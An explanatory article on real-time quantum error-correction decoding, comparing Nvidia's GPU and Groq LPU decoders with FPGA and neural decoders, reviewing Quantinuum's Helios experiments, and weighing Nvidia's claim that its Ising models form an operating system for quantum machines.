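Quantum Machines, the control-electronics maker that joined Nvidia's Boston centre, has connected its OPX1000 controller to Nvidia's decoders. Phoenix (凤凰网) reported on 1 December that the connection runs through NVQLink to CUDA-Q QEC, Nvidia's error-correction library, and supports real-time decoding. A lab that already uses an OPX1000 could therefore try those decoders without designing its own network interface.

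The 2024 paper *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* describes the two companies' earlier system, DGX Quantum. It connects the OPX1000 to a Grace Hopper, an Nvidia module that combines a CPU and a GPU, with a delay on the scale of microseconds. An appendix on NVQLink, added later, presents DGX Quantum as a reference design for NVQLink.

Nvidia says the new connection has the low delay that large quantum computers need, but the Phoenix report gives no timing and doesn't mention a quantum processor, an error-correcting code or a logical error rate. The integration is good evidence that an outside controller maker can adopt NVQLink, but it doesn't show whether a decoder can correct errors in a running program through it. The best evidence on that comes from Quantinuum.

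### Quantinuum's first GPU test

Quantinuum's Helios is a trapped-ion machine with 98 qubits. It can move its ions to apply a gate between any two of them, which suits error-correcting codes whose checks don't fit on a flat grid. One example is Bring's code, which stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones and has distance 3, so it can correct any single error. Eight distance-3 surface-code patches, which store one logical qubit each, would need 72 data qubits.

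Nvidia and Quantinuum first used this code to store information. Helios ran three rounds of error correction, and a Grace Hopper decoded the results. Nvidia reported that the error rate fell from 4.95 percent without decoding to 0.925 percent with it, a factor of 5.4. Given the uncertainties, the factor could be anywhere from roughly three to ten.

Half of the decodes took less than 67 microseconds. Tang and colleagues note that Quantinuum's requirement was 2 milliseconds, about 30 times as long. They caution that the 67 microseconds covers only decoding, and that the evidence for the complete feedback loop comes from the companies themselves.

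It is less clear how much of NVQLink this early work used. Quantinuum's *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* (March 2026) describes a system that "can be connected directly" to the company's processors with NVQLink. By December, Quantinuum said explicitly that the link was in use.

### Seven decisions during a computation

In the experiment Quantinuum published in December 2026, the decoder's output determined what the machine did next, a step that isn't needed when a machine only stores information. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes the experiment as an end-to-end demonstration of universal fault-tolerant computation, meaning that the protected qubits had every type of gate a general-purpose quantum computer needs.

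Bring's code makes some Clifford gates easy. For the other kind of gate, Helios prepared special states in a second, smaller colour code that encodes one logical qubit in seven physical qubits. It then temporarily joined the two codes and used up the special state to perform the gate on a logical qubit in Bring's code. As with the T gate, the process ends in a measurement, and the next operation depends on the result.

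A single error can flip that result and send the program down the wrong path, so at each decision Helios sent its error-correction data to the Grace Hopper over NVQLink and waited for a corrected result. The computation involved seven such decisions, according to a company statement reproduced in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026). Each decision had two possible outcomes, so there were 2^7 = 128 possible paths.

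The decoder was a conventional algorithm called BP+OSD, not an Ising model. Its first stage, belief propagation, treats the code as a network of possible errors and checks. It passes estimates of how likely each error is back and forth between the errors and the checks until the likely errors match the syndrome. When the estimates don't settle, the second stage, ordered-statistics decoding, ranks the possible errors by likelihood and solves a set of equations to find a correction that fits the syndrome exactly.

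Nvidia's released Ising decoders wouldn't have suited Bring's code anyway, because their filters are designed for a regular grid. The experiment tested Nvidia's GPU and its link to the quantum machine, but it provides no evidence about Ising on live hardware.

EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) gives the decoding times for 61,428 decoder calls. The last column shows how many rounds a superconducting processor like Google's, which takes 1.1 microseconds per round, would complete in each of those times.

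| Decoder calls | Time | Share of a 40-millisecond circuit | Equivalent superconducting rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.17 ms | 3% | 1,060 |
| 95th percentile | 6.99 ms | 17% | 6,400 |
| 99th percentile | 11.54 ms | 29% | 10,500 |
| Slowest | 34.17 ms | 85% | 31,000 |

The researchers compared these times with the 40 milliseconds Helios takes to run a circuit with one layer of gates, and even the slowest call was shorter. But more than 5 percent of the calls would have missed the 2-millisecond requirement from the earlier test. This long tail of slow calls is typical of BP+OSD because belief propagation takes a varying number of steps and, when it fails, solving the equations in the second stage can take most of the time.

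The median time was also about 17 times longer than in the memory test, probably because the decoder had a bigger problem to solve. A standard scheme repeats the checks several times around each logical gate, which uses a lot of time on the quantum processor. Quantinuum instead ran fewer checks and decoded data from the whole circuit together. This method, called correlated decoding, moves work from the quantum processor to the GPU, which is worthwhile when the quantum processor's gates are slow.

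### Fifteen times fewer errors than what?

The experiment's best-known result comes from a separate benchmark that repeated layers of logical gates in Bring's code. Decoding cut the error rate for the block of eight logical qubits from 10.79 percent to 0.719 percent per layer, a factor of 15. EconoTimes reports that these rates depend on an assumption in the model the researchers fitted to their data.

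The experiment compared results with and without the decoder's corrections. The improvement shows that the code and decoder worked, but any decoder that gave the same answers in time would have produced the same improvement. Quantinuum had already decoded in real time with CPUs in 2021. To show that this experiment needed a GPU, the company would have to run the same decoder on a CPU and find that it was too slow.

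An error rate of 0.719 percent per layer is also high for a logical operation. At that rate, a program of 100 layers would finish without a logical error only about 49 percent of the time. Quantinuum says Helios's physical two-qubit gates fail about 0.08 percent of the time, though a layer does more work than one gate because it acts on eight logical qubits at once.

The hardest test was a Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. A textbook version uses seven T gates, which would account for the seven decisions. The researchers kept the 1,205 of 1,600 runs that passed the experiment's checks. In those runs, the three qubits gave the correct output 64.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. The fidelity of the whole eight-qubit block, a measure of how close it came to the intended state, was 54.9 percent.

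The researchers did the final decoding of the Toffoli test offline, after the runs had ended. This is compatible with the claim of real-time decoding, because only the choices during the computation had to be made live, and no later operation depended on the final answer. It also means the GPU link produced only part of the reported accuracy.

Helios's lowest logical error rates come from other work. In October 2026, Quantinuum reported a distance-7 colour code that failed about five times per million rounds, but it decoded all of those results offline. Making live decisions at error rates that low would be a much bigger achievement than the December experiment, whose paper describes it as a small-scale demonstration. Still, the December experiment is the strongest evidence so far that a GPU can guide a quantum computation over NVQLink.

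### Less time on superconducting hardware

Timing requirements were fairly easy to meet with trapped ions. The median decode in December took more than a millisecond, but Nvidia (2026), in a post about its Groq chips, says real-time decoding needs a response time of around 10 microseconds. If transport takes four of those microseconds, about six remain for everything else, including decoding. The 67-microsecond decodes from the first Helios test would also be too slow.

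Neutral-atom machines are closer to Helios. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) describes a path from an FPGA to a GPU and allows one millisecond for decoding, excluding camera readout, FPGA processing and data transfer. Its tests fed simulated syndromes through the real electronics.

Live decoding works on superconducting chips. Google showed this in its distance-5 experiment, and *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits* (2024) reports a decoder that kept up with an eight-qubit experiment and returned results for fast feedback. But the sufficiently fast demonstrations that Nvidia's researchers listed in their October 2025 architecture paper all decoded small codes on FPGAs and CPUs.

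Neural decoders have come closer since then, at least in tests that measured throughput but not delay. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025) introduced Google's AlphaQubit 2, which takes less than 100 microseconds per round at distances up to 27. That is fast enough for ions and atoms but not for superconducting qubits. A faster version, with a slightly higher logical error rate, keeps pace with superconducting hardware up to distance 11 for the surface code and distance 9 for the colour code.

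Nvidia plans to work with IBM on live decoding for superconducting qubits. *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the three organisations announced a shared platform on 16 November at the SC26 supercomputing conference in Chicago. They intend to put Nvidia GPUs beside IBM's quantum computers, including its Nighthawk chip, and correct errors as the chips run. Nighthawk would be a much harder test of the link than Helios because it is a superconducting chip.

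## Are GPUs the right chips for decoding?

A superconducting machine like Nighthawk would give a GPU only a few microseconds to produce each answer. GPUs are very good at processing large amounts of work but much worse at finishing one small task quickly, so many engineers prefer other chips for decoding.

### Throughput and latency

Throughput is the number of decoding problems a chip finishes per second. Latency is the time from the arrival of one problem's data to the answer. A quantum computer needs low latency at every T gate and enough throughput to avoid a backlog.

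A GPU can decode many runs per second and still take a long time to return any one answer. In November 2026, Nvidia's researchers timed a new decoder, TCBP-JOBS, on simulated data from IBM's gross code, which stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones. One GB200 GPU took 4.09 milliseconds to decode a single run of 12 rounds. When it received 16,384 runs at once, it averaged 0.39 milliseconds per run, about ten times the throughput. But the whole batch took more than six seconds, and a program that needed one of those answers would have had to wait for the batch to finish.

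A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units. When one group of calculations is waiting for data from memory, the chip switches to another group to keep the units busy. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the future of inference at NVIDIA* describes this as a trade-off, in which GPUs process more data in total but respond slowly to any one request. With only one decoding problem, the GPU often has nothing to switch to. Many decoders also work in steps that each need the result of the previous one, and extra arithmetic units can't speed up such a sequence.

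### The 13,000-fold speedup

Nvidia announced TCBP-JOBS on 16 November 2026 under a headline claiming "up to 13,000x Faster Decoding for Error-Correction Research". The restriction to research is important because the decoder is far too slow for a superconducting machine.

TCBP-JOBS starts with belief propagation, like the decoder in Quantinuum's December experiment. On quantum codes, belief propagation's estimates often fail to settle. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026), a tutorial, explains that the checks overlap heavily, which creates many short loops in the network of errors and checks. An estimate can travel around a loop and be treated as new evidence when it returns to its starting point. TCBP-JOBS deals with this in four steps.

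1. It runs belief propagation for ten steps and keeps every intermediate estimate. For the gross code, it tracks 67,752 possible errors.
2. A tiny neural network looks at how each estimate rose and fell and converts it into a probability. A real error can produce a strong signal early on that belief propagation later abandons, so the history contains information that the final estimate lacks. This is the TCBP part, short for trajectory-calibrated belief propagation.
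3. If the estimates haven't settled, the decoder ranks the possible errors by probability. It then makes 15 more rankings with small random changes, which mostly reorder errors that were nearly tied.
4. For each of the 16 rankings, the GPU finds a correction that fits the syndrome and tries to improve it by adding and removing errors. The decoder returns the most likely correction from all 16 searches.

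The searches are independent, so a GPU can run them at the same time. This helps even with a single decoding problem.

The baseline for the 13,000-fold figure is Tesseract, a very accurate decoder from Google that searches for the most likely set of errors. Nvidia's researchers compared the two in several ways:

| Test | Tesseract | TCBP-JOBS | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the gross code | 53.5 seconds on one CPU core | 4.09 milliseconds on one GPU | 13,100 |
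| 24.2 million runs of 28 circuits | About 12 weeks on a 64-core server | 45 minutes on one GPU | 2,720 |

Both tests used simulated errors at a physical error rate of 0.2 percent and a slow, thorough setting of Tesseract. With sparsification, a shortcut that speeds up the search, TCBP-JOBS was 10 to 7,400 times as fast as Tesseract on single runs. The advantage was smallest on surface codes at low error rates.

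Comparing a whole GPU with one CPU core also exaggerates the GPU's advantage. When the researchers compared it with all 72 cores of a Grace CPU, using the shortcut, the GPU's throughput was 2.6 to 1,400 times higher. Tesseract may also get faster. *Belief Propagation-Informed Tesseract Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes* (Javed, Garcia-Herrero and Vasić, 2026) reports that using belief propagation to guide Tesseract's search reduced the number of search steps by a factor of more than 100 at low error rates, with nearly the same accuracy.

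Even the smaller speedups help people who design codes. To measure how often a good code fails, they have to decode millions of simulated runs, and repeat this for every code and noise level they want to compare. CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA、IBM・フェルミ研と量子古典協調設計プラットフォーム発表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says Nvidia released the decoder in its error-correction library on the day of the announcement. TCBP-JOBS was about as accurate as Tesseract at physical error rates from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. Tesseract was more accurate on the gross code at 0.05 percent and below, which builders hope to reach with future hardware.

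A research speedup that depends on having thousands of runs in advance doesn't carry over to a running quantum computer, which produces one stream of data and needs each part decoded before it can continue. A superconducting processor would measure 12 rounds in about 12 microseconds, and TCBP-JOBS would take about 340 times as long to decode them.

Machines with slower qubits could use the decoder. It averaged between 55 microseconds and 1.5 milliseconds per round across the codes and error rates Nvidia tried, which is fast enough for many atom and ion machines. Nvidia's researchers recommend it for those machines but haven't yet connected it to a quantum control system.

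### Wiring the decoder into a chip

An FPGA can avoid many of the delays in a GPU because its designer builds a circuit for one algorithm. Data pass directly from one part of the circuit to the next, and each step takes a known number of clock cycles. An FPGA decoder can also sit beside the control electronics and avoid most of the four-microsecond round trip to a GPU.

Riverlane, a British company that specialises in error correction, showed this with real superconducting qubits. In the eight-qubit experiment described in *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits*, its FPGA decoder averaged less than a microsecond per round and responded in 9.6 microseconds after nine rounds. That is just within the 10-microsecond target, but the decoding problem was tiny compared with those of a useful machine.

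IBM's researchers have built an FPGA decoder for the much larger gross code. Their algorithm, Relay-BP, is a version of belief propagation that gives each estimate a memory of its earlier values. The memory's strength varies across possible errors, which helps break the ties that keep ordinary belief propagation from settling on an answer. If one attempt fails, the next starts from where it stopped, as in a relay race.

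*TCBP-JOBS* cites a time of 24 nanoseconds for one step of this algorithm on IBM's FPGA decoder. The decoder could complete 500 steps in the time a superconducting processor takes to measure 12 rounds of the gross code, which is about 12 microseconds. The paper also cites another FPGA decoder, GARI, which takes 596 nanoseconds per round to decode the gross code.

Relay-BP is much slower on a GPU. Nvidia's researchers simulated a measurement involving two logical qubits in the gross code. At a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, half of the Relay-BP calls took more than 1.13 milliseconds and one in a hundred took more than 10 milliseconds. These times are about a hundred times longer than a superconducting machine could tolerate, but they don't give an exact ratio between the chips because this was a harder problem than storing the qubits.

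FPGAs have limited space, however. Jin, Yelin and Gu (2026) point out in *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* that the real-time version of Relay-BP fills more than half of a large FPGA while decoding only one of the two types of error. If the decoder were split across two FPGAs, belief propagation would have to send messages between them at every step. Each exchange takes about half a microsecond, so a hundred steps would take at least 50 microseconds. A larger code could therefore make this kind of decoder too slow even if the lab bought more chips.

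### Neural decoders from Google and Harvard

Neural networks are often accurate decoders, and engineers usually run them on AI chips. AlphaQubit 2, for example, runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Jin and colleagues report that its logical error rate on a distance-15 colour code was about 500 times lower than that of the Chromobius decoder.

The faster version of AlphaQubit 2 keeps up with superconducting hardware on small codes, but Jin and colleagues say its answers can arrive up to a millisecond late, a hundred times the 10-microsecond target. TPUs have the same weakness as GPUs because their designers also put throughput first.

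Jin and colleagues at Harvard and Berkeley put a neural decoder, Rapids, on an FPGA instead of a GPU. Like Ising's decoder, Rapids is a convolutional network. The network they started from would have needed about 50 times as many multipliers as the FPGA had, so they made three changes to shrink it.

First, Jin and colleagues replaced most of the network's filters. An ordinary filter combines every feature of a cell with every feature of its neighbours, which takes many multiplications. The new filters process each feature separately, and a step that takes fewer multiplications then mixes the results. Second, they rounded many of the network's weights to 4-bit integers and trained it with the rounded values, so it learned to compensate for the lost precision. Third, they built the multiplications by those weights into the wiring as shifts and additions. To multiply a binary number by five,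 for example, the circuit shifts it two places to get four times the number and adds the original.

Each layer has its own part of the circuit. While one layer works on a round, the layer before it works on the next round, so adding layers doesn't reduce throughput. Adding layers does increase latency, because each layer needs data from the round after the one it is processing.

On one FPGA, Rapids decodes a distance-19 surface code in under a microsecond per round. For comparison, Ising's Fast pipeline took 2.1 microseconds at distance 13. The next table sets the latency of Rapids beside those of other decoders:

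| Decoder | Chip | Code | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverlane's decoder | FPGA | Eight-qubit experiment | 9.6 µs |
| Google's real-time decoder | CPU | Distance-5 surface code | 63 µs on average |
| AlphaQubit 2, fast version | AI accelerator | Surface and colour codes | Up to 1 ms |
| Rapids | One FPGA | Distance-19 surface code | 20 µs |
| Rapids | More FPGA hardware | Distance-19 surface code | 13 µs |
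| Rapids | Two FPGAs | Gross code | 8 µs |
| Rapids (estimate) | Custom chip | Distance-19 surface code | 6.5 µs |
| TCBP-JOBS | GPU | Gross code | 4.09 ms |

The custom chip would also use about 10 watts, compared with 250 for the FPGA. But designing and manufacturing one is expensive, and its circuits can't be changed if a better algorithm appears. Few companies would want to take that risk before they know which error-correcting code they will use.

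Rapids is also accurate. At distance 19 and an error rate of 0.15 percent, it made nearly ten times fewer logical errors than standard matching and 240 times fewer than union-find, a fast decoder that researchers had already run in real time at that distance. To match Rapids, union-find would need a patch of about distance 31, with 1,921 physical qubits instead of 721. A better decoder could therefore save far more money on qubits than its chips cost.

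The Rapids results rely on simulated errors, and real noise may be harder to decode. They still weaken a main argument for putting GPUs beside quantum processors, that the best decoders will be AI models. A lab can train such a model on GPUs and then run it on another type of chip. Ising's networks would probably need similar changes to fit on an FPGA, because they use the more demanding kind of filter.

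### What GPUs offer in return

A GPU is much easier to reprogram than an FPGA. According to Nvidia, developers can program the GPU computer in an NVQLink system in C++ or Python. An FPGA decoder usually requires hardware engineers, who fit the algorithm into the available circuits and check that signals arrive on time. Researchers are still inventing error-correcting codes, so a lab that builds a decoder circuit may soon want to change it.

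*An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* describes one FPGA and GPU system that ran three very different decoders: a table of stored answers for repetition codes, belief propagation with a second stage for colour codes, and a transformer network for surface codes. The researchers switched between them by changing the software on the same machine.

Jin and colleagues have a partial answer, since they adapted Rapids to three families of codes. But they built many of the network's weights into the circuit, so if the noise changes enough to require retraining, someone has to recompile the circuit.

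GPUs can also learn the noise model that a decoder uses. TCBP-JOBS includes a method that estimates the probability of every possible error from ordinary syndrome data. It decodes the recorded data, compares how often each error seems to occur with how often the current noise model predicts it, adjusts the model and repeats. In simulations of the gross code, a decoder that assumed all errors were equally likely made 9 to 27 times as many logical errors as one that knew the true probabilities. With probabilities learned in about 10 seconds on one GPU, the decoder made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many, and after 15 minutes of learning it made 2 to 3 percent more.

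Those simulations used noise that fitted the method's assumptions, so a real processor might show a smaller improvement. But the task suits a GPU because it involves hundreds of thousands of runs and has no microsecond deadline. An FPGA decoder could also use the resulting probabilities if its designer left a way to update them.

GPUs also suit larger codes, because they have far more memory than FPGAs and can hold a bigger decoding problem without splitting it. This capacity may matter more than speed for neutral-atom and trapped-ion computers, since a machine that takes a millisecond per round gains little from a decoder that finishes in 10 microseconds instead of 500.

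GPUs might also be fast enough for superconducting machines. Quantum Machines' *Open Acceleration Stack connecting OPX1000 to CPUs and GPUs* puts the time limit for useful error correction at 10 to 20 microseconds. The round trip to the GPU leaves roughly 6 to 16 microseconds of that for decoding. That might be enough for a small, fixed neural network, but not for a long search like the one in TCBP-JOBS.

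### Nvidia's result on Groq chips

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced "a quantum error-correction breakthrough" that ran on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips called language processing units (LPUs), rather than on GPUs. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that Nvidia designed the rack to make AI models respond faster, using technology it licensed from the start-up Groq in a deal worth $20 billion. The rack was in full production by August. According to Phoenix (凤凰网), Nvidia later found that the system also suited decoding.

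A rack holds 256 LPUs in 16 trays. Nvidia's technical post from 2 December gives two main reasons why they respond quickly.

The first is memory. Each LPU has 500 megabytes on the chip itself, enough to hold several stretches of syndrome data the decoder is working on. The LPU therefore doesn't need to fetch them from separate memory chips, as a GPU often does.

The second is scheduling. Before a program starts, a compiler sets what every LPU will do in each clock cycle, even when the program runs across several racks. A GPU schedules many of its operations while the program runs, so the same calculation can take slightly longer one time than another. An LPU program's timing is predictable, so a quantum controller can time its pulses around it. At the LPU's speed of 1.5 gigahertz, a 10-microsecond deadline allows 15,000 clock cycles.

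Nvidia ran two decoders on the chips. For surface codes, it combined TCBP with union-find, which grows a cluster around each change in the syndrome until the errors inside the cluster can explain it. For codes like the gross code, it used a version of Relay-BP that decodes bit flips and phase flips together. Nvidia reported these gains:

| Reported gain | Baseline | Code |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times as fast | PyMatching on a CPU | Surface codes |
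| More than 100 times lower latency | Relay-BP on a GPU | Gross codes |
| 14 times as fast per step | FPGA decoders | Gross codes |
| Up to 5 times as accurate | Not specified | Not specified |
| Over 20 percent fewer physical qubits | Not specified | Not specified |

The speed comparisons come from a summary that one of Nvidia's AI models wrote at the top of the technical post. The summary doesn't give the code distance, error rate or number of LPUs. The accuracy and qubit figures come from Phoenix's report of the announcement.

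The comparison with GPUs is the most striking because Nvidia makes both chips and has no obvious reason to understate what a GPU can do. It also advertises its GPU version of Relay-BP as 15 times as fast as other implementations, so the baseline is unlikely to be careless. A hundredfold gain would cut the median latency in the November test from 1.13 milliseconds to about 11 microseconds. This estimate is rough because the two tests may have used different circuits, but it suggests LPUs could bring Relay-BP close to the target for superconducting qubits.

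The FPGA figure is harder to interpret. If the baseline were IBM's 24 nanoseconds per step, an LPU system would need only 1.7 nanoseconds per step, or fewer than three clock cycles. That seems too short for a full exchange of messages between errors and checks. Nvidia probably used a slower FPGA design as the baseline or adjusted for its own decoder handling both types of error at once. Even if each step is faster, the total decoding time may not fall by the same factor, because it also depends on the number of steps and the time to move data in and out.

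The saving in qubits may simply follow from the gain in accuracy. Reducing a surface-code patch from distance 17 to 15 saves 22 percent of its physical qubits. At an error rate of 0.15 percent, standard matching makes about 3.5 times as many logical errors after this reduction, according to Jin and colleagues, so a decoder five times as accurate would more than make up for it. But "up to" five times could include much smaller gains, which wouldn't always be enough to allow the reduction in distance.

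The results appear to come from tests without a quantum processor. Nvidia's post includes a diagram of LPUs, GPUs and CPUs connected to a quantum processor through NVQLink, but the caption calls it "a vision". The post says demonstrations of real-time decoding so far have used FPGAs, CPUs and GPUs. Nvidia measured its four-microsecond link time with a GPU, so that figure may not apply to an LPU.

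### Dividing the work between chips

In Nvidia's diagram, the LPU decodes the syndrome and interprets the qubit readings, the GPU learns the noise and calibrates the processor, and the CPU directs the program. Nvidia therefore expects that another chip could do the most urgent decoding better than a GPU. The division makes technical sense because calibration and noise learning involve large amounts of data and can tolerate delays.

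An LPU would also compete with FPGAs on convenience. Nvidia says researchers can try new algorithms on it without building custom hardware, an advantage it also claims for GPUs. But FPGAs are further along in tests with real qubits. For a superconducting machine today, Riverlane's experiment, though small, is better evidence than anything Nvidia has published about LPUs.

We can also learn little about Ising from the December result, because neither of the decoders that Nvidia ran on the LPUs is an Ising model. Relay-BP is a conventional algorithm with no neural network. TCBP contains one, but the version in the November paper has just 529 weights, compared with about 0.9 million in Ising's Fast model, and it improves belief propagation's estimates instead of correcting errors itself. LPUs can run neural networks, so Nvidia could try Ising on them too. On surface codes it would have to compete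 with TCBP and union-find, which already beat PyMatching by a wider margin on LPUs than Ising's headline 2.5-fold gain on a GPU.

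## Is Ising an operating system for quantum machines?

Huang's phrase "the operating system of quantum machines" suggests a much larger role than reading plots and correcting errors. An operating system shares a computer's hardware among programs, and a control plane directs the hardware that does the computing. The table below divides the work of running an error-corrected quantum program into eight jobs. Ising models help with two, decoding and calibration, but other software has to complete both.

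| Job | Ising | Other Nvidia products | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the program | No | CUDA-Q | Quantinuum, Infleqtion |
| Allocate logical qubits | No | CUDA-Q Logical (planning only) | IonQ, Quantum Art |
| Schedule operations | No | CUDA-Q Logical (planning only) | Makers of processors and controllers |
| Generate control pulses | No | None | Quantum Machines, Qblox |
| Classify readout | No | LPUs (proposed) | Quantum Machines, Qblox |
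| Decode | First stage | Decoders for GPUs and LPUs | Riverlane, Google, IBM |
| Feed corrections back | No | NVQLink carries the decoder's results | Controller makers apply them |
| Recalibrate | Interprets plots | Template for an agent | Q-CTRL, processor makers |

### From program to pulses

A compiler first translates the program into operations the machine can perform. CUDA-Q starts the translation, and the machine's maker often finishes it. According to Quantinuum's *NVIDIA CUDA-Q*, a guide for programmers, CUDA-Q converts a program for the company's machines into a standard format called QIR. A further step replaces the program's gates with the few kinds the hardware performs directly. Infleqtion uses its own compiler, Superstaq, for the last stage on its Sqale processor, according to Nvidia's account of the two companies' 2024 experiment.

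When a program for an IQM machine starts, CUDA-Q fetches the processor's current layout from IQM's server and compiles the program to fit, according to Nvidia's documentation. The same program can therefore run on different IQM processors without changes. Operating systems typically give programs a standard way to use different hardware, and CUDA-Q does this without Ising.

An error-corrected machine also needs a plan for its logical qubits that sets which code protects them, where each one is placed and how two of them interact for a gate. Some hardware makers do this themselves. IonQ's *Blueprint for Fault-Tolerant Trapped-Ion Quantum Computing* includes the company's own compiler and logical architecture. Quantum Art, which also makes trapped-ion machines, has connected its logical-qubit compiler to CUDA-Q, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Art to Advance Scalable Quantum Computing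 Through Logical Qubit Compiler* (2025).

Some of the planning has to happen while the program runs. *Architecting Instruction Execution for Scalable Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026) explains that the full list of instructions for a useful program would be impractically large. Software therefore compiles the instructions in batches and streams them to the machine fast enough that the hardware never has to wait.

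The plan can also change while the program runs. Preparing the special states that T gates use up sometimes fails, and the software then has to assign another state to the waiting gate and find a route for it. *FT-Weave* (2026), a paper on this kind of live compilation, counts compilation time as part of the feedback delay, along with readout, transport, decoding and delivery of the next instructions. A slow scheduler can therefore delay a program just as a slow decoder can, and no Ising model does this scheduling.

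The controller, made by a company such as Quantum Machines or its Dutch competitor Qblox, then turns the instructions into precisely timed pulses. Nvidia sells no equivalent. The controller normally also classifies the returning signals as 0 or 1, although Nvidia has proposed using LPUs for this.

Labs can decode without Ising, as Quantinuum did in its December experiment. Riverlane, whose decoders run on FPGAs, made the operating-system comparison years before Huang did, about a product it called Deltaflow.OS. For calibration, Q-CTRL uses Ising only as an interpreter within its own control software.

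The table leaves out an operating system's most familiar task, sharing a machine among its users. Many supercomputing centres use a program called Slurm to decide whose job runs next, and in November 2026 Nvidia published a guide to plug-ins that bring quantum processors into Slurm. Nvidia bought Slurm's main developer, SchedMD, in December 2025.

### What CUDA-Q Logical adds

Nvidia announced CUDA-Q Logical on 14 September 2026, at the IEEE Quantum Week conference in Toronto. It plans logical qubits, a task that earlier versions of CUDA-Q mostly left out. Nvidia's *Machine Model*, part of the older documentation, treats a quantum processor as an infinite register of logical qubits and hides the connections between physical ones. This makes programs easier to write, but the programs don't specify which error-correcting code protects their qubits or how many physical qubits they need.

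McCaskey, Lietz and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA-Q Logical*, describe how Nvidia's new compiler adds this information in five stages.

1. The programmer writes the program in terms of ideal logical qubits and states what counts as success.
2. The compiler places the program on an abstract machine with a limited number of logical qubits and a limited supply of the special states for T gates.
3. It chooses an error-correcting code and a procedure, called a gadget, for each logical operation.
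4. It assigns the work to physical qubits and schedules every gate and measurement, using the timing and error rates of a particular machine.
5. It plans the live control, including how syndromes reach the decoder and when the answers have to arrive.

Different specialists can supply different stages without changing the program. A researcher with a new code can add it at the third stage and try it on existing programs, and a hardware maker can describe its processor at the fourth.

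The Nvidia team tested this with a small program that makes joint measurements on ten pairs of logical qubits. On one code, measuring the pairs one after another took 17,928 two-qubit gates. A different procedure measured all ten pairs at once with only 2,838 gates, but used 215 physical qubits at the same time instead of 165. Someone had to design that procedure in advance for those exact pairs, while the slower one works for any pair in the code. The compiler could switch between them without changing the program.

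The software can also check whether a gadget performs the operation its designer claims. It simulates the gadget on qubits entangled with reference qubits, which covers every input in a single test, and compares the result with the ideal operation. When the researchers deliberately labelled an ordinary round of error checks as a bit flip, the software rejected it. It also caught a real mistake in a gadget from outside the compiler. The gadget's physical steps were right, but its description linked the logical qubits in the wrong pattern. The check covers only Clifford operations. It also assumes that no errors occur, so passing it doesn't show that a gadget can withstand noise.

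In a larger test, McCaskey and colleagues recreated a well-known plan for factoring a 2,048-bit encryption key. The original plan needs about 19.2 million physical qubits and 5.05 hours per run, and the compiled schedule came within 0.02 percent of both numbers. The plan has 28 production lines that make special states for its most demanding gates. The schedule shows that adding more lines would use extra qubits without saving time, because the program would still have to wait for rounds of error correction and for the machine to react to the results. The plan allows 10 microseconds for each reaction, the same target that Nvidia gives for real-time decoding.

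These tests used simulations and calculations, not quantum hardware. The version that Nvidia released in September stops after the fourth stage. Live control and the gadget check were still research features, although Nvidia plans to release them later. Nvidia calls CUDA-Q Logical an orchestration layer, while *Infleqtion qLDPC NVIDIA CUDA-Q Logical* (Ivezic, 2026) calls it a compiler. "Compiler" describes the released version better, because it can plan an error-corrected program but can't manage one while it runs.

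### Fermilab's three weeks

Nvidia's best-known example of CUDA-Q Logical in use comes from Fermilab. *Nvidia’s new quantum layer cut Fermilab’s design work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anna Grassellino, the laboratory's chief technology officer, said a team had explored combinations of algorithms, error-correcting codes and hardware in three weeks, work that would normally have taken about five months. Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *加码容错量子计算！英伟达升级CUDA-Q* (2026) that Nvidia presented this as a roughly sevenfold improvement in the time needed to develop fault-tolerant algorithms.

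The figure measures how long researchers spent on a design study. These studies are slow because the choices affect one another. A new code can change the number of physical qubits and the speed of each logical gate, so a different algorithm may work best. If every step uses a separate tool, the team has to redo much of the work for each combination. With CUDA-Q Logical, the team can keep the program and recompile it for a different design, so a large time saving is plausible.

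But the five months is an estimate of how long the study would otherwise have taken, not a measured time. Fermilab is also Nvidia's partner on the Ising Calibration benchmark and in November's plan with IBM. Grassellino is well placed to know how long such studies take, but results from an independent team would be stronger evidence.

Timothy Costa, who now runs Nvidia's quantum business, said the software "drastically shortens the timeline" to useful machines (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia expands CUDA-Q platform to support fault-tolerant quantum processors*). Fermilab's result supports the narrower claim that faster studies can help engineers choose a better design sooner, though they still have to build the hardware.

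The same caution applies to a result from Iceberg Quantum, an Australian start-up that used CUDA-Q Logical to model a design with the silicon-qubit company Diraq. The design would need 150,000 physical qubits for 1,000 logical ones. Nvidia said this was about a tenth of previous estimates, but Stanciuc points out that Nvidia didn't say whose estimates, and that none of these logical qubits exist.

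### AI that keeps the machine working

Huang's phrase can be read more generously. His full sentence, in Nvidia's April announcement, gives the role to AI in general and ends with AI "transforming fragile qubits to scalable and reliable quantum-GPU systems". On this reading, AI is the operating system because it keeps the machine working. A quantum processor constantly drifts and makes errors, so calibration and decoding are much more central to it than maintenance is to a laptop.

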